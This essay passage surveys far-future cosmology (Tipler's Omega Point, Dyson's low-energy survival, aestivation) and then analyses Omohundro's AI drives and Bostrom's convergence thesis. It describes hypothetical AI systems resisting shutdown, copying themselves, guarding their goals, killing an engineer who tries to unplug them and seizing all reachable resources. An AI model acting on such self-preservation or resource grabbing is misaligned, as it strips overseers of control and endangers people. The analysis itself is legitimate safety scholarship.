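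Life would also use this unevenness to get rid of the horizons. It would nudge the collapse so that light could travel all the way round the universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. Tipler, Graber and colleagues, in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, worked out a simple case in which light does this. If $R(t)$ is the radius of the universe and $t_f$ the moment it ends, the number of laps that light can still make is

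$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int^{t_f} \frac{c\,dt}{R(t)}$$

In the simplest closed universe, which contains only dust, light travels all the way around exactly once between the beginning and the end. But if the radius shrinks in proportion to the time left, light completes the same number of laps each time the remaining time halves. Since the remaining time can halve forever, light completes infinitely many laps before the end. Tipler suggests measuring time by these laps, which makes the future infinitely long.

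### Burning matter to stop the expansion

The Omega Point can occur only if the universe collapses, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion was speeding up. Tipler said he had predicted an acceleration, although he had expected it during the collapse. He proposed that our descendants would stop the acceleration so that the universe could collapse.

The Sun converts only 0.7% of its hydrogen's mass into energy when it fuses hydrogen into helium. Tipler expects future engineers to find a way to reverse the process that created matter in the early universe, which would convert all of the mass and yield about 140 times as much energy from the same amount of matter. He says they would make this their main source of energy and annihilate matter "in order to survive".

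Tipler thinks that life's destruction of matter would, as a side effect, stop the expansion of the universe from accelerating. The Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, makes an enormous negative contribution to the energy of empty space. A positive contribution must cancel it to about 55 decimal places. According to Tipler, the cancellation would be exact if the field could settle into its lowest state, but it can't while there is more matter than antimatter. In his account, the small remainder is dark energy. As life destroys matter, the field would move closer to its lowest state, and the dark energy would shrink until the acceleration faded. A closed universe would then reach a maximum size and collapse.

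Life would have to do this quickly enough and everywhere. Our descendants could burn only the matter in the reachable universe, so Tipler infers that other intelligent species must exist to burn the rest. Because of his Limited Resources Argument, he expects such species to be rare, with the nearest roughly 10 billion light years away.

### What the wish to survive adds

If the laws of physics guarantee that life will last to the end of time, Tipler doesn't need to assume that living things want to survive, because life will last whether or not they want it to. Without such a guarantee, a desire to survive would not ensure that life lasts, just as it did not prevent the dodo's extinction.

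Tipler could answer that physics guarantees life's survival by way of creatures who want to go on living. That is coherent, but it reverses the usual order of the argument. We would have to infer what intelligent beings want from how the universe ends, rather than observe what they want and predict what they will do. The evidence for those desires would then be only as good as the evidence for the Omega Point. It would also show only that enough beings, in enough places, do what the collapse requires. Others could still prefer not to go on living, and even those who burned the matter might want only enough energy for the next year.

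The theologian and philosopher Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, asks what would happen if humanity decided not to colonize the cosmos. Tipler's theory does not allow that decision unless somebody else takes our place. Mutschler finds the same ambiguity in Marx's theory of history, in which the outcome is certain but people still have to bring it about. Tipler also advised his readers to support space travel and a giant particle accelerator, even though his theory treats the outcome as inevitable.

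Slowing the expansion by annihilating matter makes the difficulty worse, because it depends on cooperation between species that can't communicate. If one species annihilates all the matter it can reach while those in neighbouring regions ration theirs, it uses up its fuel without causing a collapse. A species that wanted to last forever would have to stake its survival on what others were doing 10 billion light years away, and if it thought they would ration their matter, it would do better to ration its own.

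Tipler strongly links wanting to last forever with wanting everything. He argues that in a closed universe, information processing can continue to the end only if it eventually takes place throughout the universe. Even life at "the bare subsistence level" would have to expand until it filled all of space, and he concludes that "mere survival dictates expansion". This would be a good reason to take everything, but only for a being that already wanted to last forever and believed Tipler's physics. A being content with a few billion years could ignore it, and so could one that expected the universe to expand forever and had another plan for surviving in it, such as Dyson's.

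### Problems with the physics

Tipler's case for a collapse depends on black holes destroying information, and many physicists think they don't. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference at Windsor Castle that he was one of them. Leonard Susskind and Gerard 't Hooft had proposed that everything inside a black hole is also encoded on its surface. Bekenstein had pointed out that Hawking's radiation is not completely featureless, so information could leak out a little at a time, although he hadn't shown that all of it does. Hawking at first believed that the information was lost and unitarity failed, but he changed his mind in 2004. If information escapes as a black hole evaporates, the universe can expand forever without breaking any law of physics, and the second step of Tipler's argument fails.

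Tipler replied that the other solutions all require new laws of physics, whereas his uses only known ones. But his solution requires the whole universe to collapse, which is a lot to assume about the future in order to avoid revising the theory of black holes.

In an article on life at the end of the universe, the cosmologist George Ellis and his colleague D. H. Coule disputed the claim about information. They argued that near the end of any closed universe, the limit on information depends on area, whether or not there are horizons. The information that life can store would then fall to zero just when Tipler's argument requires it to become infinite. Tipler calculated in reply that if the area limit applied, the second law of thermodynamics would fail once the collapsing universe reached an energy of about 50,000 GeV, far below the energies at which physicists expect their theories to break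 down. He concluded that the area limit can't hold there, so there must be no horizons.

The calculation gives a reason to doubt that the area limit holds so near the end, but it doesn't show that horizons cause the conflict with the second law. Someone who expects horizons can conclude instead that the area limit doesn't apply to an entire collapsing universe. That would remove the conflict, and with it Tipler's reason for saying that there are no horizons.

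Tipler and colleagues show that a universe can contain black holes and still have no event horizons. Their example requires an unusual form of energy to dominate the collapse, and they concede that in a real universe ordinary radiation, and eventually the unevenness of space itself, would overwhelm that energy. They therefore rely on the idea that something in the real collapse would remove the horizons. No one steers the collapse in their example, so life isn't logically necessary for a universe to end without event horizons.

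Tipler says that life is needed anyway because the ending is so improbable. This fits badly with the rest of his cosmology. *Genesis* argues that the laws of physics forced the universe to begin in one unique state, with zero entropy and zero temperature, without anyone there to arrange it. If the beginning was unique and physics never loses information, the laws have already fixed the ending, and it makes little sense to call it too improbable to happen unaided. This would be so even if Tipler replied that the second law permits a special beginning but not a special ending. Oppy asks a similar question, "Why an Omega Point and not an Alpha Point?"

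Tipler's 1994 book has another proof, which a reviewer in *The New York Times* called rather circular. Tipler maintained that a universe exists physically only if it contains observers, and that it would stop existing the moment the last of them died. He concluded that since our universe exists, life must go on forever. Oppy objects that the universe existed without life for most of its past. The later argument from black holes does not use the premise about observers, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply to it.

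Oppy also doubts that anything could survive the end of a collapse, when even protons and neutrons would break apart. Tipler's definition of life doesn't require protons, but someone would still have to explain what the computers could be made of. On his *tipler page*, Anders Sandberg, who writes about the far future, adds that evolution is blind and often leads to dead ends. Insects can't grow much larger because of how they breathe, and intelligence might reach a similar limit long before it could manage a universe.

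The annihilation of matter is the most speculative part. Krauss (2007), in *More dangerous than nonsense*, lists things that Tipler says physicists know but that they don't, including the nature of dark energy and the reason there is more matter than antimatter. Tipler's brake needs an answer to both, and the two answers must be connected in exactly the right way. He did propose to test the idea by checking whether the radiation left over from the Big Bang passes through certain filters more easily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature.

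Ellis, reviewing the 1994 book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" and compared it to an undergraduate joke. The review is less useful as an argument than his article with Coule, but it gives a fair idea of how many cosmologists saw the book. The physicist David Deutsch was the best-known exception. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he defended the physics of the Omega Point but rejected Tipler's religious conclusions. He was interested in computation. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes his summary, in which the universe is finite in space and time but memory, computing steps and energy "are all unlimited". That summary does not imply that the universe must have inhabitants or that they want to live forever. Deutsch later stopped defending the physics too, writing in 2011 that observation had ruled the theory out.

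### Is the universe going to collapse?

Tipler accepts that if the expansion of the universe accelerates forever, intelligent life will eventually die out and his entire theory is false. *The Beginning and the End* treats the 1998 discovery that the expansion is accelerating as evidence against him. Krauss said in 2007 that all the evidence so far was against the collapse that Tipler's theory requires.

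These judgements came before the hints from DESI that dark energy is changing. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its density, $w$. As *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) explains, $w$ is exactly −1 if dark energy is the unchanging energy of empty space, and can vary over time if dark energy is something else. The strength of the evidence for a varying $w$ depends on the dataset. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) scored several datasets separately and found some support in the second batch of DESI data and in one catalogue of exploding stars, and strong support in two other such catalogues.

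Even if dark energy is fading, the universe may not collapse. The same paper predicts that matter will dominate the expansion again in the distant future. That would slow the expansion, but the universe could keep expanding ever more slowly forever unless something pulled it back.

In the model from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025), a negative cosmological constant eventually makes the universe collapse. A cosmological constant is a fixed energy of empty space, and a negative one pulls space together. For now, a field whose energy is slowly decreasing outweighs it. With the values that best fit the data, expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, when distances between galaxies are 1.7 times what they are today. The universe then contracts and ends about 20 billion years from now.

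The data behind this precise forecast are rather loose. Luu and colleagues say that a wide range of values for the constant fits, and a value of zero, with no collapse, is also consistent with the measurements. When their program searched positive and negative values together, it got stuck on a positive one, so they searched the two ranges separately and found that the best negative value fitted better. Gialamas's estimate, which also favours a collapse, likewise depends on one model of how dark energy fades. All the measurements are of the past and are compatible with quite different futures. The evidence makes a collapse more likely than it seemed in 2007, but nobody has a reliable figure for how likely.

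The collapse that Luu and colleagues describe helps Tipler's argument less than one might expect. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, he says he can rule out universes with a negative cosmological constant, by arguments he promised to publish elsewhere, so he had rejected this kind of collapse. Luu and colleagues also treat space as flat, whereas he needs it to be closed. And their collapse happens without anyone burning matter to start it, so it gives no reason to think that the universe contains anyone who wants to cause a collapse.

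The collapse would also come too soon for life to fill the universe first. In their best-fitting model, light that leaves Earth today reaches only about 14 billion light years before the end, compared with Ord's figure of 16.5 billion, on the same scale, for a universe that accelerates forever. A civilization that set out now could reach about two thirds as many galaxies as it could without a collapse.

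## Dyson's scheme for surviving without end on limited energy

Dyson (1979) argued in *Time Without End* that in a universe that expands and cools forever, a society could have infinitely many thoughts on a fixed store of energy. If he was right, a being could want to live forever without needing most of the matter within its reach. Tipler later reached almost the opposite conclusion, that life could last forever only by filling the whole universe.

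### Colder thoughts cost less

A computer that erases a bit of information has to give off some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.4 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) gives the energy needed for each erasure as $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature and $9.6 \times 10^{-23}$ joules at 10 kelvins, so the same energy allows thirty times as many erasures at the lower temperature.

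A computer can avoid most erasing by keeping all its intermediate results and then running backwards to clear them, which in principle takes no energy. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it must still erase something whenever it corrects an error or needs fresh memory. Any thinker with a limited memory must therefore use some energy, though it needs less at lower temperatures.

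Dyson assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged and could be rebuilt out of something that works at low temperatures. He also assumed that a copy of a creature running at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference. Each thought would take half as much energy, and the copy would have half as many thoughts per second, so it would use energy at a quarter of the rate. Dyson admitted that no experiment could test this.

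Suppose that a society spends half of its energy $E$ in its first waking period, half of what remains in the second, and so on:

$$\frac{E}{2} + \frac{E}{4} + \frac{E}{8} + \dots = E$$

Suppose an intelligence spends half its remaining energy in each period. After ten periods it has less than a thousandth of its energy left, and after twenty less than a millionth, but it never runs out. If it also halves its temperature each time, each thought takes half as much energy as in the period before, so it can have just as many thoughts in each period. There is no last period, so there is no limit to the number of thoughts.

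### Why the society has to sleep

Cooling down makes it harder to get rid of waste heat. Dyson proved that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat his society produces falls only with the square. At half the temperature, the society would produce a quarter as much heat, but the most it could radiate would fall to an eighth. Below some temperature, a society that stayed awake would warm itself up. For a society as complex as humanity, built from as much matter as the Earth's biosphere, that limit is about $10^{-21}$ kelvins. If the society could never get any colder than that, each thought would use at least a fixed amount of energy, and its store of energy would eventually run out.

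Dyson's solution was hibernation, since a sleeping society produces almost no heat while its radiators go on working. At half the limiting temperature, the society has to sleep half the time, and at a tenth of the limit, nine tenths of the time. In the halving example, once the society is below the limit, each waking period lasts twice as long as the one before and takes up half as large a share of the cycle, so each full cycle takes four times as long as the last.

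In Dyson's example, the society's temperature and the fraction of time it is awake both fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. By the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age, the society would be awake about 3% of the time, at a little under 10 kelvins. In those 138 trillion years, it would have had about 500 billion years' worth of experience.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the human species could keep this up forever on $6 \times 10^{30}$ joules. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though the Sun actually emits that much in a little over four. By his formulas, the same society would use as much energy in about 110 billion years if it stayed warm and awake. The estimate is rough and covers only what human bodies use, at 200 watts each, with nothing for heating or industry. Even if the true figure is a thousand times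 higher, the Sun emits that much in about six months.

Dyson calculated that the energy of a galaxy could forever support a society $10^{24}$ times as complex as ours. So a society that could already live forever on less might still want a galaxy's energy to have a richer life.

### A floor under the temperature

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argued that this acceleration makes his scheme fail. If the density of dark energy stays constant, an event horizon surrounds us, and according to quantum theory the horizon fills space with very faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg and colleagues give the temperature as about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvins. Cooling anything below that temperature would take a refrigerator, which itself uses energy.

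Once Dyson's society reaches that temperature, the energy it needs per thought stops falling, but the energy it has for each waking period keeps halving. Each period therefore allows half as many thoughts as the one before, so the total is finite, though it could still be enormous. If the society could use all the energy from Dyson's few hours of sunlight at the lowest temperature, it would have about $10^{50}$ moments of thought, each equivalent to a second of human experience.

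Krauss and Starkman also argued that any civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy, even if the acceleration stopped. Expansion thins matter out, so a mining machine would have to sweep up an ever larger volume to keep collecting energy at the same rate. Gravity could pull in distant matter, but in an expanding universe each object can only attract matter from a limited distance. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, propose a way round this. If space expands even slightly unevenly, gravitational waves create differences in temperature, which a civilization could use to process information without limit.

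Hibernation also has a practical problem, because it requires an alarm clock, which uses energy. Any clock built from a finite amount of matter will eventually break, and if it breaks while everyone is hibernating, nobody will wake up to repair it.

This would matter only in the very distant future. Krauss and Starkman estimate that there is enough energy for creatures with metabolisms like ours to last more than $10^{50}$ years, and they say the limits they found are perhaps of more philosophical than practical interest.

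### Analogue and digital life

Their most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite object has a lowest energy level, separated by a gap from the next one. Once the object is so cold that its thermal energy is far below that gap, it can no longer absorb or emit energy. It might still store information, but it couldn't think.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) argued that he and Krauss and Starkman were both right, but about different kinds of life. A digital device, such as a computer, stores information in separate states with fixed gaps between them, and it will eventually freeze. An analogue device, such as a slide rule, uses quantities that vary continuously. Dyson's example of analogue life was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact by electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools it spreads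 out, and the number of states available to each grain grows with the cube of the square root of the cloud's size. A cloud four times as wide has eight times as many states per grain, so it never runs out of states for thinking. Krauss and Starkman had not conceded, and Dyson expected new arguments from them.

This is a good answer to the objection about energy gaps, but it doesn't address the problem of a lowest temperature. A cloud at that temperature can't cool any further, whether its thoughts are analogue or digital. It also can't spread out forever in an accelerating universe, because parts of it would end up beyond one another's horizons.

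Dyson's scheme has a better chance if dark energy is fading. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, studied universes in which the expansion keeps accelerating but dark energy gets weaker. In many of them the lowest temperature falls quickly enough for Dyson's society to live forever. Its memory would still be finite, because the matter it could use to build more would have moved out of reach, so they concluded that life might be immortal but no individual would be. Dyson had hoped for more, because he thought it hardly worthwhile to be immortal if one had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience.

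Dyson's scheme could work only if dark energy kept fading towards zero, and cosmologists still disagree about whether it is fading at all. If it levelled off above zero, the universe would still have a lowest temperature. Dyson calculated that his society would need infinite energy for a finite life if the universe collapsed, although Tipler disagreed.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues asked what a civilization should do if it wants to compute as much as possible and there is a limit to how cold the universe can get. They suggested that it might gather resources, then sleep until the universe is colder. They called this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it as a reason we see no aliens.

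The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 2.7 kelvins. It will reach its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when, by Landauer's formula, each joule will allow about $10^{30}$ times as many bit erasures as it does now. A civilization that waited until then could do more computation by converting the mass of the Earth to energy than it could by converting the entire observable universe today.

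The gain in practice would be much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues think that a realistic computer might run at about $10^{-8}$ kelvins, because below that temperature most of its errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and a civilization that waited until then would still gain a factor of about 270 million.

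Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no reason to wait. Charles Bennett was one of the founders of the theory of reversible computing, and Robin Hanson is the economist behind the colonization race. They argued that the case for waiting assumes that a civilization must dump all its disorder into the background radiation, where the price depends on the temperature. But it could put the disorder somewhere else. Any collection of matter that has not reached equilibrium, such as a hot body and a cold one, can absorb more disorder. If $S$ is its present entropy and $S_{\max}$ the most it could have with the same energy, both measured in units of $k$, the number of bits it can be used to erase is

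$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{\ln 2}$$

This formula does not include the temperature of the universe. A civilization could run an engine between the hot body and the cold one today and get as many erasures as if it had waited a trillion years to run it.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only once a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the useful energy in it. All that would remain to exploit is the temperature difference between its lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. If it drew on that difference continuously as the sky cooled, it would gain almost nothing, so it should wait until the end and use it all at once. It could postpone the wait by boxing in some of the background radiation and running an engine between the box and everything else, for as long as it could find matter to build boxes. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the cooling of the universe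 is an extra reason to "take control of as much of the universe as possible", including matter with no useful energy in it.

Their thermodynamics seems right, and it removes the main reason for sleeping now, but it assumes a civilization with nearly perfect engines. The more waste heat a civilization's engines leaked into the sky, the more it would gain by waiting. They also say it is unclear whether even the late reason to wait would hold in a more realistic model of the universe.

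### Reasons to save, to guard and to spend

If Dyson's scheme works, a being that only wants to last forever has little reason to take more energy than it needs, because doubling its supply would not make an endless life longer. It might want a reserve in case of accidents, but a few stars would provide an enormous margin.

If there is a lowest temperature, twice the energy supports about twice as much life. A being that wants to live as long as possible will then always have a use for another star. So although Krauss and Starkman's argument counts against living forever, it makes it more likely that a being hoping to do so would want everything it could reach.

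A being that cared only about living forever, and not about living a very long time, might behave differently. In a universe with a lowest temperature, it could not live forever whatever it did, so it would do best to plan for the chance that dark energy fades completely. In that case, a small store of energy would be enough.

But saving energy can take a lot of matter. By Garrett's figures, a flat radiator needs about ten square centimetres to shed one watt at room temperature, but 425 square metres, roughly a basketball court, at 12 kelvins. A civilization short of building material would therefore do better to run hot, while one short of energy would want to run cold and might take apart a great many asteroids to build its enormous radiators.

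Saving resources for later is riskier if other civilizations might take them. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization could satisfy modest wants by staying at home and waiting, but expansive civilizations might be around. They expect a sleeping civilization to leave machines on guard to stop anyone from wasting its resources, and perhaps to prevent younger species from launching self-reproducing probes. It might also threaten to destroy its own stores if anyone invaded, so that an invader would gain nothing. Such a civilization could control a cluster of galaxies for a trillion years while using hardly any of it.

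If Bennett and colleagues are right, a civilization that fears robbery could simply use its stored energy straight away. With good enough engines, it would get just as much thinking done and leave nothing to steal. That would suit a being that wants to think as much as possible, but not one that wants to exist as late as possible. Using the energy early would also suit a being that discounts the future, since even a tiny yearly discount rate makes a reward in 1.4 trillion years worthless today. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilization that sleeps through the wait will experience it as an instant, so it may not discount the reward much. But its guards would have to stay active and follow their instructions for about a hundred times the present age of the universe, with nobody awake to correct them.

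## The paperclip maker and the argument of Omohundro and Bostrom

Tipler's Darwinian premise covers only beings that evolved. A newly built machine has no ancestors that survived long enough to breed, so if it tries to stay in existence, it must have some other reason. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design have such a reason, because a machine can usually do more towards its goal, whatever that is, if it still exists and has plenty of resources. Five years later, Bostrom turned this into a general thesis and applied it to resources as far away as the edge of the reachable universe.

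### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro presented his paper at a conference of AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008. He asked them to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that unless its designers took great care, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By his definition, an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it is a neural network or a theorem prover.

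The robot would want to improve itself, because the effort of finding a better search algorithm once would help it in every later game. If the designers lock the robot out of its own code, the lock is another obstacle to playing better chess. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a second machine to do the calculations it won't do itself.

It would also want to keep its goal. If someone made it care about checkers too, it would spend less time on chess, which is a loss by the standards it has now. In Omohundro's more dramatic example, an arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as an agent that might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show its enemies the change so that they would leave it alone.

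The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it. It might keep copies of itself in several places in case something happened to one. Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot expected an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill the engineer, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

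Finally, playing chess takes computing power, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Almost any goal requires some space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro expected systems to want these resources soon, since a system that got them early could use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Most of the universe's resources are in space, so he expected the systems to want to go there.

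Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. He pointed out that most adults fill in their tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object. He reduces each drive to a single sentence. For example, anyone who wants to play chess well, and could play better with extra resources, ought to get them. He thinks the same logic applies to companies, insect hives and bacteria.

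The sentence is hard to dispute, but for some goals more resources eventually stop helping. Chess has about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. A robot whose goal was to make a table of the best move in each could use up the whole Earth, at a few hundred thousand atoms per position, but would then have no use for a second planet. The goal that Omohundro gave his robot in 2013, to win as many games as possible against good players, has no such limit.

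Omohundro also expects advanced systems to remove the inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, because she would always prefer the next city to the one she was in. Evolution corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now, whereas a machine could look for all its weaknesses before any rival exploited them. Bostrom is less sure that it would try. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by keeping a few inconsistent beliefs.

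### Bostrom's convergence thesis

Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He does not say that all intelligent agents will, and he attaches conditions to most of his examples.

An agent whose goal extends into the future can often advance that goal later if the agent still exists. This gives the agent a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life.

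Keeping the same goal may matter to it even more. A program can move to another computer or make an exact copy of itself, so it may not care what happens to any particular body. A copy with the same goal would carry on the work, which the original would stop doing if its goal changed. Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goal might be a key part of what survival means for such beings.

Bostrom had found this reassuring in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Someone who wants to turn himself into a person who would hurt you is not your friend, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly should not choose to become anything else. Human goals are less stable. For example, people who don't particularly like children sometimes decide to have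 one, expecting to love it when it arrives. Philosophers have since disputed whether rational agents in general would protect their goals.

Greater intelligence and better technology also help with most goals, but they have drawbacks. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks an agent would value extra intelligence very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then decide what happens to everything within reach.

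### From one planet to the reachable universe

In 2003, before the thesis had been stated, Bostrom described what is now its most famous illustration. He imagined a superintelligence whose designers had mistakenly given it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would start turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. This machine, now known as the paperclip maximizer, is extremely good at achieving its goal and has no malice.

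In 2012, Bostrom argued that a great many other goals would have the same result. People often accumulate much more than they need because they want status, friends or mates. A machine with no rivals might not have these motives, but Bostrom calls it entirely unwarranted to expect that it would stop once it had enough computers to run on. With advanced technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, simulated civilizations, spare copies of itself and defences. Getting more would also take little effort. As in Tipler's plan, the machine would have to make only one successful self-reproducing probe, so the extra resources would need to be only slightly useful to it.

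Bostrom applies this even to agents that seem to want very little. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of the rest of the universe to build computers to plan how best to use the planet, and defences to protect it. An agent that wanted 32 paperclips could make them, check that they met the specification, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before. But if checking used up nothing the agent cared about, and it had nothing more useful to do, it would go on checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

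The result would be a sphere of machinery, centred on the home planet and growing at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach. Bostrom says that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead a superintelligence to expand like this if it had no serious rivals and could do so using few resources. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything. An agent that suspected it had powerful neighbours, or that it was living in a simulation, might have reasons to behave differently.

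The case of the home planet is less convincing than the others. Benford's worry about mutating probes applies here, because an agent that filled the sky with self-copying machines would create a new danger to the planet it wanted to protect. Bostrom himself says that a superintelligence without rivals might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability. If its planet is already very safe, building more defences might add more risk than it removes.

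### Three paperclip makers

How much an agent wants depends heavily on exactly what its goal is. Suppose that three equally intelligent machines make paperclips. One wants as many paperclips as possible, counting every clip that anyone ever makes. Another wants a million paperclips with the greatest possible certainty. The last wants as many as possible by midnight on Friday. They will value another century of life, or another star, very differently.

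The machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over all time would gain far more from the Sun than from the Earth. The Earth contains enough iron for about $2 \times 10^{27}$ paperclips. The Sun is only about one part in 800 iron, but it is so massive that its iron would make about $2.6 \times 10^{30}$, more than a thousand times as many. Because the machine values every clip equally, it would want a second star as much as the first. It would also want to survive for as long as it could make more clips, which could be a very long time with billions of galaxies to collect.

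But even this machine has no reason to live forever. Once it had used up all the other material it could reach, it would do best to turn as much of its own body as it could into paperclips. A machine would have a reason to go on if its goal could never be finished, like the one Bostrom mentions that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. Whether it could continue forever would depend on the physics that Dyson argued about with Krauss and Starkman.

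A machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips needs only a tonne of wire. Suppose that when it finishes, it calculates a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted, and each independent recount makes this doubt ten times smaller. The first recount raises its probability of success by 0.0000009, and each later one adds a tenth as much as the one before. Using another century or another star can raise this probability only by a tiny amount. But if the machine has no other goal, it will take the star for even that small gain.

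The machine would soon stop recounting if it cared even slightly about something else. Suppose each recount disturbs the neighbours, and the machine dislikes this as much as a one-in-a-billion drop in its chance of success. It would stop after three recounts, because a fourth would not be worth the disturbance. A crudely built machine might stop even if it cared about nothing else. If it stored the probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, its computer would round this up to exactly 1 after eleven recounts.

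The machine that wants clips by Friday has no use for another century or another star, because nothing that happens next week can add to Friday's total and the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. But until midnight on Friday, it is about as dangerous as the machine that wants as many clips as possible with no deadline. It would fight hard against anyone who tried to unplug it on Thursday, and it would want every factory and bank account it could get.

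After Friday, the machine with the deadline would have no reason to do anything, including clearing up. If the quickest way to make clips had been to build factories that build more factories, they might still be running on Saturday, and the machine would have no reason to stop them. The deadline also has to be part of the goal. If engineers gave a battery that died on Friday to the machine whose goal is to make as many clips as possible ever, it would spend the week building a successor.

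### A paperclip maker that discounts the future

Now suppose that the machine that wants as many clips as possible gives each year's clips only 95% of the weight of the previous year's. If it makes the same number every year, everything after the first century accounts for

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6% of the total value. Tipler's fast probes would need 4 million years to cross the galaxy, and a paperclip made then would count for about $10^{-89{,}000}$ of one made today. All the iron in the galaxy's stars would make something like $10^{41}$ clips, so the far side of the galaxy is worth essentially nothing to the machine now.

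A machine that discounts the future might still launch space probes, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. If it plans to launch a probe in a hundred million years, the resources it would use and the resources the probe would gather are about equally distant, so discounting reduces the value of both by nearly the same factor. When the time comes to launch, the decision depends on the delay between using resources and getting something back.

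Suppose that a probe and its fuel use up enough material to make $10^{15}$ clips, or a billion tonnes. A planet like the Earth would yield 2 trillion times as many clips, so even with the discount, the launch would be worthwhile if the new clips arrived within about 550 years. Tipler's fast probes need 100 years for each trip. The machine would therefore have a reason to go to the next star, and then to the one after that, and it could fill the galaxy even if it never cared about the far side.

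Its impatience would affect what it took, though. Using only the Sun's light, it could take the Earth apart in about a week, but taking the Sun apart would require tens of millions of years. The machine would therefore value a star far less than its planets. It might leave most of the matter behind, as Hanson expects of his frontier colonists.

Discounting would also stop the machine at the edge of the galaxy, unless it found stray stars close enough together to use as stepping stones. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so even at the speed of light, the discount factor for the journey is about $10^{-56{,}000}$. No galaxy contains enough iron to make up for that. If the machine had only the chemical rockets of 1980, which would take nearly 17,000 years to reach the next star, it would never leave the solar system.

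### What kind of goal leads to the stars

An agent will want every galaxy within reach only if more resources always help with its goal. They always help with an unbounded goal, as long as the agent can turn them into more of what it wants. With a bounded goal, they can keep helping only by making the agent very slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Such tiny gains would motivate only a single-minded agent, because even a slight concern for something else would outweigh them.

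An agent with an unbounded goal can be dangerous even if it also values other things. Suppose that a machine values each human life as much as a trillion paperclips. It would value all 8 billion of us at $8 \times 10^{21}$ clips, but the iron in the Earth would make about 240,000 times that many. For its values to protect us, the machine would have to value us far more than that or follow a rule that no number of paperclips could override.

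An agent that discounts the future can still spread from star to star if each step brings benefits soon enough. But it will want distant galaxies, or plan for them from the start, only if it hardly discounts at all. The conclusion that an agent will seek to survive indefinitely and consume the universe's resources therefore holds most clearly when its goal is unbounded and undiscounted, and nothing else it cares about can outweigh that goal.

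Bostrom may be right that an extremely wide range of possible goals would lead an agent to expand into space, but we can't infer from this how many of the goals people actually give machines would do so. People often want a finite job done by a certain date. Theorists have since proved versions of the thesis for simplified agents, and others have looked for such behaviour in real AI systems.

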